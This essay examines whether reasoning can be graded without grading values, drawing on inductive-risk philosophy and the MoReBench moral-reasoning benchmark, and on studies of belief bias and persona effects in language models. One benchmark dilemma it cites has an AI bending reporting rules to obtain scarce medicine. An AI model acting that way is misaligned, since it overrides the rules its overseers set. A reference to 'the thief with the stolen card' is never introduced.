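Suppose a friend asks what you think of her play an hour before it opens. A wise person notices that she is nervous and that it's too late to change the script, and concludes that criticism can wait. A con artist might notice the same things, but he would treat her nervousness as an opportunity to win her trust, while the wise person would treat it as a reason to be kind. So good values aren't necessary for perceiving the situation accurately, but they affect which facts count as reasons and what they are reasons for.

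The philosopher Linda Zagzebski went further in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), arguing that intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and thoroughness are a kind of moral virtue. On her account, a virtue involves both a characteristic motive and reliable success, and the intellectual virtues share the desire for knowledge as a motive. Good reasoning would then involve at least one value, since a person who didn't care about the truth couldn't fully have these virtues.

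People can care about the truth for different purposes. A burglar may be thorough and open-minded about where a house's alarm is, because he will fail if he gets it wrong. Zagzebski could answer that he lacks the real virtue because he wants knowledge only as a means, but a grader reading his reasoning would struggle to tell him from someone who has it. Wanting the truth also doesn't determine how long to look for it, which depends on what else matters.

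### How much evidence is enough

The best-developed argument against neutrality comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such an error inductive risk.

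The argument can be made exact with the standard rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it's false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it's true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is better when

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose two people reason faultlessly from the same evidence about a food additive and agree that there is a 70% chance it's safe. One thinks approving a dangerous additive would be nine times as bad as banning a safe one, while the other thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad.

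| | Wrongly accepting costs nine times as much | The two errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that it is safe only above | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of accepting at 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected cost of rejecting at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Conclusion | Reject | Accept |

They reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. The same numbers also affect how long they should keep investigating. A test that settled the question for certain would reduce the more cautious person's expected loss by 0.7 and the other person's by 0.3. If running the test adds a loss of 0.5 on the same scale, the first should run it and the second should stop. A rubric that penalised either of them for stopping too early or too late would depend on a judgement about how bad each mistake is.

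### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. In the food additive example, both people would report 70%, and their disagreement would no longer be part of the science.

Jeffrey points out that the stakes of accepting a hypothesis often depend on how people use it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may use in countless decisions with different stakes.

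Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 70%. But having a degree of confidence isn't obviously the same as accepting a claim about it. You can be fairly sure that it will rain without having decided exactly how sure you are. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that, for fundamental practical reasons, these scientists can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

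Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists risk error long before they report a probability, when they choose a method, decide how to classify their data and interpret the results. In a given study of whether a chemical causes cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter threshold for statistical significance reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers, and a laxer one does the reverse.

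Suppose researchers give a chemical to 50 rats and leave another 50 untreated. They find clear tumours in 10 of the treated rats and 6 of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Tissue from another 8 treated rats and 1 untreated rat is borderline. If the researchers count these as tumours, the totals become 18 and 7, and the difference passes the usual 5% test for significance. A government that receives only the final probability won't know that it depends on how the researchers classified the borderline tissue.

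A defender of Jeffrey could say that researchers should make these choices by aiming only at accuracy, or should report the result both ways. Reporting every version quickly becomes impractical, because ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. Aiming at accuracy helps only when one option is clearly more accurate. Otherwise the researchers still have to choose, and Douglas thinks they are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of choosing wrongly.

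Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, as when concern for people rules out a cruel experiment, from an indirect role, in which values determine how much risk of error to accept and therefore how much evidence someone needs. Neither role permits wishful thinking, because values don't change which conclusion the evidence supports. For example, hoping that a chemical is safe is never evidence that it is safe.

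A language model can often follow Jeffrey's advice by telling the user how confident it is. It can't do this when deciding whether to answer a risky request, since it must either give the information or withhold it. A written policy could state how bad each mistake would be, but the model would still be applying someone's values.

### Scoring moral reasoning without scoring the conclusion

*MoReBench* (2025) is a practical test of how far graders can separate the quality of moral reasoning from its conclusion. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI either advises a person or acts on its own. In one, the user asks whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked for them. In another, an AI could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

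A group of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for the dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify a consideration, explain how two considerations interact or recommend a practical step. Each has a weight from −3 to +3, based on how much meeting it helps or harms a response. GPT-OSS-120B then judged which criteria each model's chain of thought met. Two experts also judged a sample of responses and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75.

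To check whether the rubric favoured one answer, the researchers chose 30 dilemmas and had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Good arguments for different conclusions can therefore receive similar average scores under the same rubric.

With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a difference of several points. Equal averages could also hide a rubric that favoured one conclusion in some dilemmas and the opposite one in others. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible and removed scenarios with content they considered undesirable. Even if the rubrics are neutral between reasonable answers, they aren't neutral between all values. About 8% of the criteria concerned avoiding illegal or harmful advice, so the thief with the stolen card would lose marks however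 well he reasoned.

The table gives the average percentage of criteria that 14 reasoning models satisfied in their chains of thought.

| What the criteria assessed | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6 |
| Logical integration of considerations | 47.9 |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1 |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1 |

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other. Their scores correlated weakly, between −0.25 and 0.22, with their performance in mathematics, programming and general reasoning and with their popularity with users. This fits Millière's claim that skill at mathematics doesn't automatically bring skill at weighing norms, but 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Longer chains of thought also had more chances to meet criteria,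 and for some commercial models the researchers could see only a summary of the chain.

A separate set of 150 dilemmas tested whether models could reason within a particular moral theory when told to. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. They averaged 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make. The researchers suggest that Kantian and utilitarian ideas may be more common in academic writing, or that current training methods may favour them. But each theory had its own 30 dilemmas, so some sets may have been harder.

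The experts had to write different criteria for each theory, because a consideration that is essential to one may be irrelevant to another. A utilitarian who never asks who would suffer has missed the main issue, but a contractarian could ignore suffering that doesn't affect what people would agree to. So even a grader who ignores the conclusion has to rely partly on the theory to decide which omissions are faults.

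### When beliefs and personas affect logic

A standard can be neutral even if people don't apply it evenly. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but it is invalid because the same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that cats are flowers. People are more likely to miss the mistake when they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In 2022, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models show a similar effect, reasoning more accurately when the logically correct answer is also the believable one.

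An assigned persona can affect accuracy too. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta and colleagues asked chat models to answer reasoning questions as people of various religions, races and political views, or as people with a disability. Some personas made the models less accurate, although the correct answers did not depend on the persona. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may be less affected.

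These results concern how well models reason, not what good reasoning is. We can call the wrong answers mistakes only because the right answer doesn't depend on the reasoner's beliefs or identity. The results do give developers a reason to test a model's logic under different personas, since it might apply a neutral standard more strictly to conclusions it is inclined to reject.

### One argument, two graders

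Two graders with different values can show which standards are neutral. Suppose a model writes, "Spraying would halve the number of mosquito bites. Trials in two towns found no harm to people. So our town should spray." One grader cares only about human health, and the other also cares about bees.

| Standard | Would the graders agree? |
|---|---|
| Validity | Yes. The conclusion doesn't follow without a premise about what the town ought to do. |
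| Consistency | Yes. If the model said elsewhere that one trial caused rashes, both would object. |
| Relevance | No. Only one grader thinks that ignoring bees is a fault. |
| Sufficient evidence | Not always. Two trials may be enough for someone who thinks bites are worse than a small risk from the spray. |
| When to stop | Not always. Whether a third trial is worth its cost depends on how bad a mistake would be. |

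Both graders would accept the argument as valid if the model added the premise that the town should do anything that halves bites and has shown no harm to people in trials. The grader who cares about bees would reject that premise but could still agree that the conclusion follows from it. Validity and consistency are neutral because they concern how claims relate to each other, whatever the claims are about. For the same reason, they can't be used to show that a goal is bad, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could meet both standards perfectly.

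The other standards become more neutral if someone specifies which effects count and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The two graders could then agree on whether the model had considered the right things and gathered enough evidence, at least where the specification was clear. But their agreement would depend on values written into the rubric, and a developer who used the rubric as a reward would be training the model to reason according to those values.
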